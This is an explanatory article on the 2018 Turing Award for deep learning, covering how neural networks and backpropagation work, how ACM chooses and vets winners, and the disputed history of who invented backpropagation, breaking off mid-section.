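# The 2018 Turing Award for Deep Learning and the Distribution of Credit for Neural Network Research

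## Who won the 2018 Turing Award, and what was it given for?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 A.M. Turing Award for their work on deep neural networks. These are layered programs that are tuned on data rather than written rule by rule, and most present-day artificial intelligence runs on them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, announced the award on 27 March 2019 and presented it at a banquet in San Francisco on 15 June. This timing has caused some confusion about the award's year. *Hinton Shares 2019 Turing Award for Deep Learning* (Spice, 2019), from Carnegie Mellon University, where Hinton once taught, dates it by the announcement.

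The award is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing and is often called the Nobel Prize of computing. An ACM committee picks the winners from nominations. Google, where Hinton was then a vice-president, funds the $1 million prize, which the three winners shared. Hinton planned to give part of his share to the humanities at the University of Toronto, according to *Neural Net Worth*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM.

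The award was given for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the sixteen-word citation reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). The citation includes no techniques or dates. Those are in the press release, in which ACM (2019) listed nine accomplishments, three for each man.

### What a neural network is

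A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed function to get the number it passes on. With inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. One common function, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear function such as this, a stack of many layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

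The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the data (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), the last gives the answer (a score for "cat"), and those in between are called hidden layers. A network with many hidden layers is called deep. Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with a deep network that had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights.

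Training means finding good values for those numbers. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Someone supplies an example with its correct label, and the program measures the error, E, between the network's answer and the label. It then shifts every weight w a little in the direction that makes E smaller:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that one weight changes, and η is a small step size. Repeating this update over many examples is called gradient descent. ∂E/∂w is hard to work out for a weight deep inside the network, because that weight affects the output only through other units. Backpropagation starts at the output and uses the results for each layer to compute those for the layer before it, so one backward pass gives the rates for all the weights.

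The hidden units learn to respond to useful features of the data without anyone specifying those features. Researchers call the resulting patterns of activity internal representations. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, gives the example of a network in which the words "Tuesday" and "Thursday" produce very similar patterns, so what the network learns about one day carries over to the other without further training.

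### Why the approach was out of favour

When Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, neural networks had a bad name. Three years earlier Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, a book on an early kind of network in which inputs connect straight to outputs, and had proved that such networks have severe limits. Many readers took the verdict to cover neural networks of every kind. "It didn't actually say that, but that's how the community interpreted the book," Hinton told Communications of the ACM. (ACM's press release dates the use of neural networks for recognising patterns to the 1980s, which is too late by decades.)

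Two other doubts persisted after the book. Many researchers doubted that a solution would emerge from connecting units at random and supplying data. Others expected training to get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights where every small change increases the error even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. LeCun says experiments, rather than theorems, showed that bad local minima were rare and that larger networks got stuck less than networks just big enough for their task.

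Neural networks fell out of favour twice. Work on backpropagation revived interest in the mid-1980s, but LeCun told Communications of the ACM in 2019 that people then "abandoned the whole idea" for about ten years from the mid-1990s. ACM describes the laureates in those years as "among a small group who remained committed". Most of the testimony for their persistence comes from the laureates themselves, and "abandoned" is too strong. An invitation-only workshop on neural networks met in Utah every year from 1986 to 2012, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published LSTM (long short-term memory), a network for sequences that later became very widely used. Still, the three did spend a long time on a subject that most of their own discipline had written off, though Hinton recalled that psychologists were kinder to it.

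Bigger datasets and faster processors, especially graphics chips, ended the argument over neural networks. Hinton credits them with the "phase shift" that turned neural networks from a curiosity into a practical method.

### Three careers

Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and tried carpentry before he turned to artificial intelligence. The historian Thomas Haigh traces his path from Edinburgh to a group of cognitive psychologists in San Diego in *Yoshua Bengio* and its two companion biographies for ACM. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published two papers on backpropagation in 1986. He had also introduced the Boltzmann machine with David Ackley and Terry Sejnowski. This is a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. By 1986 he was teaching at Carnegie Mellon, which he left after five years,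 partly because he opposed the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme. He moved to Toronto and stayed there, apart from three years in London. In 2012 he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered ImageNet, a contest in recognising a thousand kinds of object in photographs, and almost halved the error rate. Google bought their company the next year.

LeCun trained as an engineer in Paris and finished his doctorate there in 1987, having independently developed a form of backpropagation. In 1988 he joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, where he developed the convolutional network. In such a network, the same small set of weights is applied at every position in the image, so a detector for a short vertical stroke works wherever the stroke lies. The network therefore needs far fewer weights and trains faster. Banks used a system built on convolutional networks to read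 the amounts on cheques, and LeCun estimates that at one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques written in the United States. He moved to New York University in 2003 and set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013.

Bengio, the youngest, moved from Paris to Montreal at twelve and earned all three of his degrees at McGill University. He told the McGill Reporter, in *Yoshua Bengio co-recipient of A.M. Turing Award*, that he discovered neural networks while looking for a master's topic. After a year at MIT and time at Bell Labs, he joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. His best-known early paper, from 2000, trained a network to represent each word as a long list of numbers, now called a word embedding. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so a network can handle a new sentence if it was trained on similar ones. His group later added attention to machine translation, which lets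 a network weigh the parts of a sentence by their relevance to the word it is producing. With his doctoral student Ian Goodfellow, he developed generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial images or other data and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

The three winners' careers are connected. In 1985 LeCun described his algorithm to Sejnowski at a workshop in the French Alps. According to LeCun's account in Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), Sejnowski went home and told Hinton about a "kid in France" working on the same things. Hinton sought LeCun out at a conference in Paris a few months later, and then was the external examiner of his thesis. The examination was in French, which Hinton did not speak. "The only thing I understood in his thesis was the equations," he told the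 University of Toronto for *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. LeCun spent 1987–88 as a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group. During that year he gave a talk at McGill, where he noticed that Bengio, then a master's student, asked unusually good questions. He later hired Bengio at Bell Labs.

In 2004 Hinton set up a research programme on neural computation and perception at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), with LeCun and Bengio as members. He directed it until 2013, and the other two then ran it together. The programme paid for regular meetings, and Hinton especially valued the unofficial ones before a yearly conference in Vancouver, where a small circle could discuss unpublished ideas without explaining the basics. LeCun places the start of the deep learning revolution there. All this makes it hard to separate the three men's contributions,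 and ACM did not really try. Its press release presents their influence on each other as part of the achievement.

Hinton left Google in 2023 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In 2026 he is campaigning for controls on AI, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global containment body. Bengio directs research at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and chairs the International AI Safety Report. LeCun left Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2025 and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the technology.

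### The nine accomplishments

ACM titled its list "Select Technical Accomplishments" and noted that the laureates' achievements were not limited to those listed. The dates, co-workers and verbs below come from the press release.

| Laureate | Accomplishment | Date | Co-workers named | What ACM wrote that he did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Backpropagation as a way for networks to form internal representations | 1986 | David Rumelhart, Ronald Williams | "demonstrated" |
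| Hinton | Boltzmann machines | 1983 | Terrence Sejnowski | "invented" |
| Hinton | Better convolutional networks | 2012 | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever | "improved" |
| Bengio | Neural networks joined to probabilistic models of sequences | 1990s | none | "combined" |
| Bengio | Word embeddings and attention | 2000 for embeddings; none for attention | none; "his group" for attention | "introduced" |
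| Bengio | Generative adversarial networks | since 2010 | Ian Goodfellow | "developed" |
| LeCun | Convolutional networks | 1980s | none | "developed"; "first to train" one on handwritten digits |
| LeCun | Better backpropagation algorithms | none | none | "proposed an early version" |
| LeCun | A broader view of neural networks, including systems built from trainable modules | none | Léon Bottou | "proposed" |

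The last entry is the idea that a programmer can assemble a learning system from ready-made blocks and let the software adjust them all together by backpropagation. Every major deep learning toolkit works this way. LeCun counted the work among his proudest, but on the day of the announcement he told Facebook that Bottou is "really the one that deserves credit for this".

The laureates also gave their own history of the field in their award lectures. Hinton and LeCun spoke in Phoenix on 23 June 2019, at a gathering of computing conferences that drew 2,700 people, according to Communications of the ACM (2019). ACM's *Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun Deliver Turing Lecture at FCRC 2019* (2019) lists their talks as "The Deep Learning Revolution" and "The Deep Learning Revolution: The Sequel". Bengio gave his lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in Germany.

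The joint written version, *Deep Learning for AI*, appeared in July 2021. In it, Bengio and colleagues are fairly generous about the 2012 contest, attributing the victory to the more than one million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected and to Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics chips. They describe the winning network as having "a few novelties" but otherwise being the kind that LeCun and his collaborators had worked on for years. The article is also, unavoidably, a history by participants, and 35 of the 87 works it cites were written or co-written by at least one of the three.

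### Four meanings of credit

People who argue over this award often mean different things by "credit", and at least four senses need keeping apart.

The narrowest kind of credit is for first publication, or priority. It goes to whoever published the result first, even if nobody read the paper, and dated documents can usually settle who that was. A second kind is for the first working demonstration, which means getting a method to run on a real problem when it had previously been only a proposal or had run only on toy cases. A third is for discovering that a method, which may be old and already working, can handle a class of problem nobody had tried it on or had thought it could handle. The last is for influence on later work, meaning what other researchers did because of a publication. Influence is the hardest to establish because it depends on luck, reputation and where the paper appeared,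 as well as on its content.

ACM's wording gives different kinds of credit. "Invented", used for Boltzmann machines, implies priority, and "introduced", used for word embeddings, does too on a natural reading. "First to train a convolutional neural network system on images of handwritten digits" claims a first working demonstration. For backpropagation, ACM wrote only that Hinton "demonstrated" what the algorithm allowed networks to do. This credits him with showing what the method was good for and leaves open who devised it. Retelling tends to blur this distinction. Within three months, Communications of the ACM wrote that Hinton "helped to develop backpropagation".

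In practice, the senses can apply to different people, and backpropagation is again the obvious example. Haigh writes that others, among them the American researcher Paul Werbos, had worked independently along similar lines "without much impact". Hinton attributes the impact of the 1986 work to a summary in the journal *Nature* and to the effort he and his co-authors put into compelling demonstrations. Both accounts are compatible with the view that Werbos, or someone earlier, has priority.

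An objection can therefore succeed against part of the award but not the rest. Schmidhuber, the most persistent critic, argues chiefly that other people published first. If he is right, that undermines the entries that depend on the words "invented" or "introduced". The citation is harder to challenge on those grounds because it honours the work for making deep neural networks important to computing, which is mostly a claim about influence.

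## How does the ACM choose Turing Award winners?

A committee of about ten computer scientists chooses the winners from written nominations and deliberates in private. ACM publishes the selection criteria and the committee members' names, but not the candidates, the letters or the committee's reasons. The rules have changed over the years, and few of the documents describing them date from 2018–19, when the committee chose Hinton, LeCun and Bengio.

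### What goes into a nomination

Nearly anyone can nominate a candidate. ACM's *Guidelines on Conflict of Interest* (2024) bar the society's president, other officers and top executives from nominating or endorsing anyone for an ACM award, and bar committee members from doing so for the award they judge. The University of Illinois' *Turing Award*, an undated notice for its staff, omits these exceptions and states that there is no restriction. According to a recent notice from the University of Guelph in Canada, the ideal nominator is a recognised member of the field who works outside the candidate's organisation.

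The most detailed description of a nomination file is for the 2008 award, ten years before the deep learning award. *ACM A.M. Turing Award Nominations Solicited*, in Communications of the ACM, lists a curriculum vitae, a letter from the nominator and letters from at least three endorsers. The nominator had to describe the candidate's work and identify the contribution that deserved the award. ACM did not want all the endorsers to be close colleagues of the candidate, and preferred them to come from more than one organisation. An earlier call in the same magazine, when the prize was $100,000, had almost the same requirements. The number of letters may have changed by 2018, but the file for that year's three winners was probably similar.

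ACM has become more explicit about what endorsers should show. In 2008 it mentioned only "substantive letters of support" from prominent people across the candidate's field. The Guelph notice adds that the letters should give clear evidence of lasting impact. The 2024 guidelines give examples of what weakens a nomination, such as too many endorsements from the candidate's or nominator's own institution, or letters that only repeat the nomination. A useful endorser is therefore someone outside both institutions who can explain what the work changed.

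ACM also wants one main achievement. It considers long-term influence, but the 2008 call required "a particular outstanding and trendsetting technical achievement" as the principal claim to the award. The University of Cambridge's *AM Turing award* (2019) has nearly the same wording for nominations closing in January 2020, a year after the deadline for the 2018 award, so the requirement was almost certainly in force when the three won.

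The requirement fits awkwardly with a press release that lists nine accomplishments. Only the nomination letter would show which of the nine came first, or whether the nominator made a separate claim for each man. ACM seems to apply it loosely. ACM honoured Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman for 2020 partly for their textbooks, and Avi Wigderson for 2023 partly for "decades of intellectual leadership".

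Neither the 2008 nor the 2019 wording mentions priority. A trend-setting achievement is one that other people followed, so the criterion is mainly about influence. A committee could apply it faithfully without asking who published an idea first. Endorsers may raise that question, but ACM asks them for evidence of impact.

In a newsletter of 29 November 2018, ACM (2018) gave 15 January 2019 as the nomination deadline for the awards it would present at its June banquet, including the Turing Award. It announced the winners on 27 March, ten weeks after the deadline. In between, the committee had to read the files, compare candidates from every branch of computing and agree on a winner, which left little time to trace an algorithm's origins through decades of old papers. The committee may have had the file on the three winners for longer than ten weeks, though, because each ACM committee decides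 whether to carry nominations over from one year to the next. ACM has since moved the deadline, which was 15 December 2024 for the 2024 awards.

### Who sits on the committee

ACM's president appoints the members of the selection committees, according to an article in Communications of the ACM from about 2010. The president draws on names from the co-chairs of the Awards Committee, which oversees all the selection committees, and on suggestions from others in the society. Members of most selection committees then served for three to five years, and some became chair towards the end of their terms. The committees did much of their work by email and telephone, but the Turing committee also met in person for a full day each year. The terms listed in ACM's current roster of Turing committee members suggest that the system was much the same in 2018–19. Because the terms overlap, a president inherits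 most of the committee from earlier presidents.

Under the 2024 guidelines, the committee may draw up its own list of potential candidates and ask a member to contact a possible nominator. The member has to keep that conversation general and may not comment on a draft. In an undated notice, ACM tells candidates not to contact committee members about anything to do with their nomination.

ACM's roster lists the years each member served. Ten people served in both 2018 and 2019, and they presumably chose the 2018 winners.

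| Member | Main field | Years on the roster |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Aiken (chair) | Programming languages | Member 2014–2018, chair 2018–2019 |
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics | 2018–2021 |
| Michael Carey | Databases | 2016–2019 |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Cryptography | 2017–2021 |
| David Heckerman | Probabilistic machine learning | 2016–2021 |
| Jon Kleinberg | Algorithms | 2018–2022 |
| David Patterson | Computer architecture | 2018–2022 |
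| Joseph Sifakis | Verification of hardware and software | 2017–2022 |
| Olga Sorkine-Hornung | Computer graphics | 2017–2020 |
| Alfred Spector | Distributed systems | Chair 2017–2018, member 2018–2020 |

This list is inferred from members' years of service, not taken from a record of who took part. ACM's *Awards Committee*, a separate roster, confirms Aiken as chair. Applied to 2023–24, the same method gives exactly the ten names that ACM (2024) printed in its awards booklet as the committee for the 2023 award. It would not detect a member who stepped aside for a single year, which the present rules allow.

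Goldwasser, Patterson and Sifakis had already won the Turing Award, so past winners clearly help choose new ones. Patterson joined the committee in 2018, the year ACM announced his prize. None of the ten was chiefly known for neural networks. Heckerman, a specialist in another kind of machine learning, came closest. Most of them must have relied heavily on the letters for the details of who had done what in the field.

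### Conflicts of interest and Google's money

The 2024 guidelines are also the fullest statement of ACM's rules on conflicts of interest. They are marked "last updated" 6 September 2024, so an earlier version existed, but some of the rules may not yet have applied in 2018–19.

Committee members must tell the chair about their ties to candidates before any discussion begins. They must report any close personal or working relationship within the past four years, and any candidate from an institution where they work or have worked in that time. Thesis advisers and their former students must declare the connection however old it is. Members must also report anything else that could affect their judgement. Those with a conflict recuse themselves by making no comment on that nomination before or during the decision and leaving while the others discuss it. If the chair has a conflict, a deputy chair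 takes over.

If the same rules had applied in early 2019, the four-year window would have reached back to early 2015. A committee member who last worked with Hinton in 2012 could normally have stayed in the room, but one who had been his doctoral student in the 1980s would have had to leave. The discussions are confidential, so nobody outside the committee can tell whether any member did leave.

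Committee members may not nominate candidates. If a member turns out to have nominated or endorsed one, either the committee sets that nomination aside for the year or the member steps down for the year. A newly appointed member who has already endorsed but not nominated someone may stay for the first year and sit out the discussion of that candidate. Members also cannot win the award during their term. ACM seems to have already been following this rule in 2018–19, since the committee roster, which goes back to 2012, shows that four people who have won since then have served on the committee, all of whom joined after winning.

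These rules cover only ties to candidates. A committee member would not have to declare being a friend or an enemy of someone who may have a claim to the same work but is not a candidate.

Google paid for the prize and also employed Hinton, which ACM (2019) disclosed in its June newsletter. LeCun, who shared the money, worked for Facebook, one of Google's competitors. There is no public evidence that Google influenced the choice, but the committee deliberates in secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence even if it existed. In its general policies on awards, archived in August 2022, ACM states that individual donors should have "no expectation" of a seat on the selection committee. This is only modest reassurance, because the text is later than the award and the clause covers endowed awards, which run on the earnings of a fund, whereas ACM describes Google's contribution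 simply as financial support.

### How far the committee relies on the file

The clearest account of what the committee itself checks came from a controversy over the 2020 award, which ACM gave to Aho and Ullman. A group called CSForInclusion responded with an open letter to ACM about Ullman's statements concerning Iranian students. It asked what checks ACM had made and whether ACM's values on diversity and inclusion counted in the decision.

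ACM's *Response to the Open Letter from CSForInclusion*, issued on 19 April 2021, says that the committee members and the co-chairs of the Awards Committee first learned of Ullman's statements from social media, after the announcement. During the selection, ACM had made its routine check for ethics complaints against him and found none. Otherwise it had relied on the nomination and the letters, and it wrote that "No red flags were raised in the nomination package." It added that the criteria emphasised technical achievement and lasting impact.

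Critics were not satisfied. ACM had honoured Ullman partly for books that educated generations of students, and *The 2020 ACM Turing Award is a step against diversity*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, argued that his conduct undercut that contribution. On this view, the committee had misjudged his contribution as well as overlooking something about his character.

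ACM promised to change the form so that nominators and endorsers would have to report any breach of its Code of Ethics, or behaviour inconsistent with its values, that they knew of. Any such report would lead to further examination of the candidate. The University of Guelph's *A.M. Turing Award 2021*, a notice for nominations closing in January 2021, gives advice on choosing a nominator without this requirement. The university's *A.M. Turing Award 2023* repeats the advice and adds that nominators and endorsers "will now be required" to make the declaration. Several of ACM's special interest groups, which run their own awards, said they would adopt the new policies too. In the *2020 ACM Turing Award Statement*, SIGCHI, the group for human–computer interaction, and its co-signatories said they would also ask nominators how a candidate exemplified diversity and inclusivity.

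The Ullman case is an imperfect guide to disputes over credit because it was about conduct, and committee members are likely to know more about the history of computing than about a colleague's remarks on students. But by ACM's own account, the committee missed something because nobody had put it in the file, and critics brought it up soon after the announcement. The committee could miss an obscure paper from decades earlier in the same way, especially if no member specialised in the subject. A nominator has little reason to mention a rival's earlier work, and the new declaration does not require it.

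### What secrecy hides

The article of about 2010 described the names of nominees, nominators and endorsers as "strictly confidential". The 2024 guidelines forbid committee members to tell outsiders about their discussions at any time, or to discuss the winner before ACM issues the press release. A similar policy very probably applied in 2018–19, since the rules were much the same before and after. The committee tells unsuccessful candidates nothing. On rare occasions the chair may encourage a nominator to try again or advise against it, but may not assess the candidate's qualifications.

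As a result, nobody outside the process can know who else was considered for the 2018 award, who nominated the three winners, or whether they were nominated together or separately. The public record also doesn't show whether the committee ever considered Schmidhuber.

This last gap matters because his absence from the list of winners could mean either of two things. If nobody nominated him, the committee may never have compared his work with that of the winners, and critics could blame it at most for not prompting someone to nominate him. If the committee had a nomination for him and passed him over, it made a judgement about his work. The guidelines require committee members to keep silent, but a nominator could discuss his or her own letter without breaking them, so part of the answer could still come out.

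### How many people can win, and whether they must be alive

The published criteria don't limit the number of winners or exclude people who have died. ACM has often described the prize as going to "an individual", but has never treated that wording as binding.

The ACM has given 60 Turing Awards, for the years 1966 to 2025, to 81 people. Forty-two awards had a single winner, 15 were shared by two people, and three were shared by three. The three-way awards went to Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman for 2002; Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis for 2007; and the deep learning laureates for 2018. Sharing has become much more common, with only six of the 34 awards up to 1999 having more than one winner, compared with 12 of the 26 since then.

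Three therefore looks like a customary maximum, though the committee could exceed it. ACM has gone far beyond three for other prizes, giving its 2017 Software System Award to 15 people for Project Jupyter, a set of programming tools. How many people can share a prize can affect who is remembered. In 1996 ACM gave its Kanellakis Award to six people for public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Five of them later won Turing Awards for the same subject, three for 2002 and two for 2015, but the sixth, Ralph Merkle, has not won one.

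ACM can also mention someone in a citation without giving that person the award. The 1975 award went to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for work done "in collaboration with J. C. Shaw and others", but Shaw did not share it. The 2018 press release similarly mentions co-workers of Hinton and Bengio who did not share the award.

One of those co-workers, David Rumelhart, had died in 2011. It is unclear whether ACM could still have honoured him. Its 2024 booklet marks three recipients of other awards as posthumous, including Michael West, who shared the 2016 Software System Award, so ACM does not rule out posthumous awards in general. The booklet marks no Turing Award as posthumous. The latest Turing Award, for 2025, went to Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard for founding quantum information science. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Congratulations to 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award Recipients*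 traces their 1984 breakthrough to the insights of "their late collaborator Stephen Wiesner", who is not among the winners.

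## Who invented backpropagation?

Nobody invented backpropagation alone. Control engineers had its central idea by about 1960. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general method as a way to study rounding errors, and soon afterwards the American Paul Werbos proposed using it to train neural networks. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered the method in 1982 and said he had not known of the earlier work. Hinton learned of it from Rumelhart and at first argued that it would not work.

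### How the algorithm works

The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input, one hidden unit and one output, joined in a chain by two weights. Suppose the input is 1, the weights are 0.5 and 2, and each unit passes on what it receives unchanged. The hidden unit's value is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the correct answer is 0 and the error is half the squared difference, the error is ½ × 1² = 0.5.

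Working back from the output gives the rate at which the error changes with each quantity.

1. The rate for the output equals the difference between the output and the target, which is 1.
2. The output is the second weight times the hidden value, so the rate for the second weight is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
3. For the same reason, the rate for the hidden value is 1 × 2 = 2.
4. The hidden value is the first weight times the input, so the rate for the first weight is 2 × 1 = 2.

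With a step size of 0.1, the first weight drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the second from 2 to 1.95. The output becomes 0.3 × 1.95 = 0.585, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. The first weight changes four times as much because the second weight doubles any change in the hidden value, while the hidden value of 0.5 halves the effect of a change in the second weight.

Multiplying rates along a chain in this way is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. A real network needs two additions. A hidden unit usually feeds several others, so its rate is a sum, and each unit puts its total input through a nonlinear function f. Let x_j be the total input to unit j, y_j = f(x_j) its output, and w_ji the weight on the connection to it from unit i. Then:

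∂E/∂x_j = ∂E/∂y_j × f′(x_j)

∂E/∂w_ji = ∂E/∂x_j × y_i

∂E/∂y_i = Σ_j ∂E/∂x_j × w_ji

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published these equations in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986). The last equation uses the rates for one layer to compute those for the layer before it, so a program can repeat the three until it reaches the input. They work only if f has a useful slope, f′. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a slope of zero everywhere else, which wipes out the error signal. Most neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s used such units.

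A simpler way to find the rates is to test each weight in turn. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the error from 0.5 to about 0.502, which gives a rate of about 2, as before. But this takes a separate run of the network for each weight, plus one with nothing changed. For the 2012 image-recognition network, that would mean about 60 million runs to learn from a single photograph. Backpropagation takes one run forwards and one backwards, because it computes the rate for each hidden unit once and reuses it for every weight leading into that unit.

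Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimisation specialist Phil Wolfe on a common misconception that computing a function of n variables together with all its rates of change must take about n + 1 times as much work as computing the function alone. Wolfe put the usual figure at 1.5 times. For calculations that consist only of additions, subtractions and multiplications, Griewank gives a limit of three times as many multiplications, however large n is.

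Applying the chain rule naively, by multiplying along every route from a weight to the output and adding up the results, would not help either. A network with ten hidden layers of ten units has ten billion routes from any one input to an output. Working backwards merges the routes at each unit. This uses more memory, because the program has to keep every unit's output from the forward run (the 0.5 in the example) until the backward run uses it. The saving in computation also depends on the calculation ending in a single number, such as the error. Griewank points out that no similar shortcut exists for a calculation with many separate results.

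### The work before 1986

Schmidhuber's *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014) draws on the papers of the 1960s and 1970s and on conversations with some of the pioneers. Schmidhuber has a stake in the wider dispute over credit, but Griewank, a mathematician with no part in it, gives much the same account of the main points.

| Work | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Kelley, 1960; Arthur Bryson, 1961 | Gradients for controlled processes, found by working back from the end | Neural networks |
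| Stuart Dreyfus, 1962 | A simpler derivation, from the chain rule alone | Neural networks |
| Shun'ichi Amari, 1967 | Gradient descent for layered networks | A general and cheap way to compute the gradients |
| Seppo Linnainmaa, 1970 | The cheap backward method for any calculation, with computer code | Any application to learning |
| Paul Werbos, 1974 | The method at work on a statistical model, and some discussion of neural networks | A trained neural network |
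| Paul Werbos, 1982 | An application to neural networks, in print | Much influence |
| David Parker, 1985; Yann LeCun, 1985 | Independent versions for neural networks | A wide readership |

Control engineers faced the problem in another form. A driver, for example, may want to stop at a certain spot while using little fuel. The car's position and speed at each moment depend on its position and speed just before and on how hard the driver is pressing the pedal. To improve the journey, an engineer needs to know how changing the pedal setting at each moment would affect a final score for stopping place and fuel use. The efficient method is to work backward from the end of the journey, at each moment multiplying the effect on the car's next position and speed by their effect on the score. The moments correspond to the layers of a network and the pedal settings to its weights. Liu, in *backstory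 of backpropagation*, derives both procedures side by side and concludes that control theory "practically compels us to find backpropagation".

Kelley worked on flight paths. Bryson's 1961 paper was about "multi-stage allocation processes", according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Dreyfus first circulated his chain-rule version that year as a RAND Corporation paper. In 1973 he used gradients computed this way to adjust a controller's parameters, which is close to learning.

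Amari, a Japanese mathematician, came closest to neural networks in the 1960s. He proposed training layered networks by gradient descent, and Schmidhuber points to a 1968 simulation in which Amari and a student trained two layers of a five-layer network. In a 1995 interview quoted by Liu, Rumelhart accepted that Amari had probably made the discovery, but added that "he didn't do anything with it". That is a little harsh if the simulation counts. But gradient descent is only a way to use gradients, not a way to compute them. Schmidhuber himself lists Amari among those who minimised errors by gradient descent, and traces the efficient method of computing the gradients to Linnainmaa.

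Other neural network researchers missed both ideas. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, sent error signals back from the output to a hidden layer and in 1962 called this a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", but he used rules of thumb rather than derivatives. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single layer by gradient descent, but they could not add another because they kept using units whose output jumped between values. Widrow later said that they would have given their "eye teeth to come up with something like backprop".

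### Linnainmaa's rounding errors

Linnainmaa, who enrolled in the University of Helsinki's first computer science class in 1967, wrote his master's thesis on rounding errors. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so every step of a long calculation adds a small error, and he wanted to know how much these errors change the final result. The total change is approximately the sum of each step's rounding error multiplied by the rate at which the final result changes with the value computed at that step. Linnainmaa calculated these rates by working backwards from the result. This procedure is backpropagation when the calculation is a neural network and the result is the error in the network's output.

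Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and he published part of it in English only in 1976. Griewank says there was little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. Liu searched the bibliographies and found that hardly anyone had cited Linnainmaa's Finnish-language thesis before the 2010s.

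Even Linnainmaa may not have been the first to think of the method. According to Griewank, the chemical engineer Gerardi Ostrowski discovered and used it about five years earlier, though the publication Griewank cites for this dates from 1971. Gary Hachtel and colleagues used a version to design electronic circuits. Bernt Speelpenning arrived at it in 1980 while working on compilers, programs that translate code for a machine. Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient takes much more computation than the function itself. So many people found the method independently that it was evidently within reach of anyone who needed a lot of derivatives and had a computer.

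### Werbos's long wait

Werbos did have neural networks in mind. As a doctoral student at Harvard in about 1971, he proposed a "little method for adapting multilayer perceptrons" to his teachers as a course project. One of them was Larry Ho, who had written a textbook on optimal control with Bryson. By Werbos's account, Ho and his colleagues doubted that the method would work and asked for theorems. Werbos then looked for a patron and explained to Minsky that the key was to stop using units that jump between 0 and 1. Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that he could not get involved.

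Werbos wrote up the method on its own, and this time the committee told him it would work but was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He finally got his degree in 1974 by using it to fit a political science model of nationalism and assimilation to historical data. He also programmed it into a statistics package at MIT. A 1978 article mentioned the method but left out the appendix explaining it because of page limits.

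Liu takes nearly all of this from an interview that Werbos gave in 1993, so the account relies on Werbos's own memory of being mistreated. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, also remembered the neglect. He recalled that Werbos lent him the thesis in 1975 and that it got buried under the papers on his desk. He wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned neural networks.

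Sources disagree about how much of the algorithm for neural networks was in Werbos's thesis. Vu-Quoc and Humer (2023), in *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics*, quote a 2015 survey in which Schmidhuber calls the thesis's discussion of networks "preliminary" and dates the first real application to a paper that Werbos wrote in 1981 and published in 1982. Liu thinks Werbos most deserves to be called the originator, because he had the idea early and because others took it up after 1982. The first reason is good, but the second is doubtful because Rumelhart found the method independently in 1982 and later said that he "had no idea" of Werbos's work.

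Parker and LeCun both published in 1985. Parker's version, "learning-logic", came out as an MIT technical report. LeCun's appeared in French in the proceedings of a Paris conference in June. It was for networks of threshold units, which have no useful slope, so he sent back a desired value for each hidden unit instead of a derivative. This makes his algorithm closely related to backpropagation but not quite the same.

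### Rumelhart persuades Hinton

Rumelhart started from Widrow and Hoff's rule for training a single layer of simple units. He reasoned that a smooth nonlinear unit behaves almost like a linear one for small changes, so the rule should extend to several layers. He recognised the result as gradient descent only afterwards.

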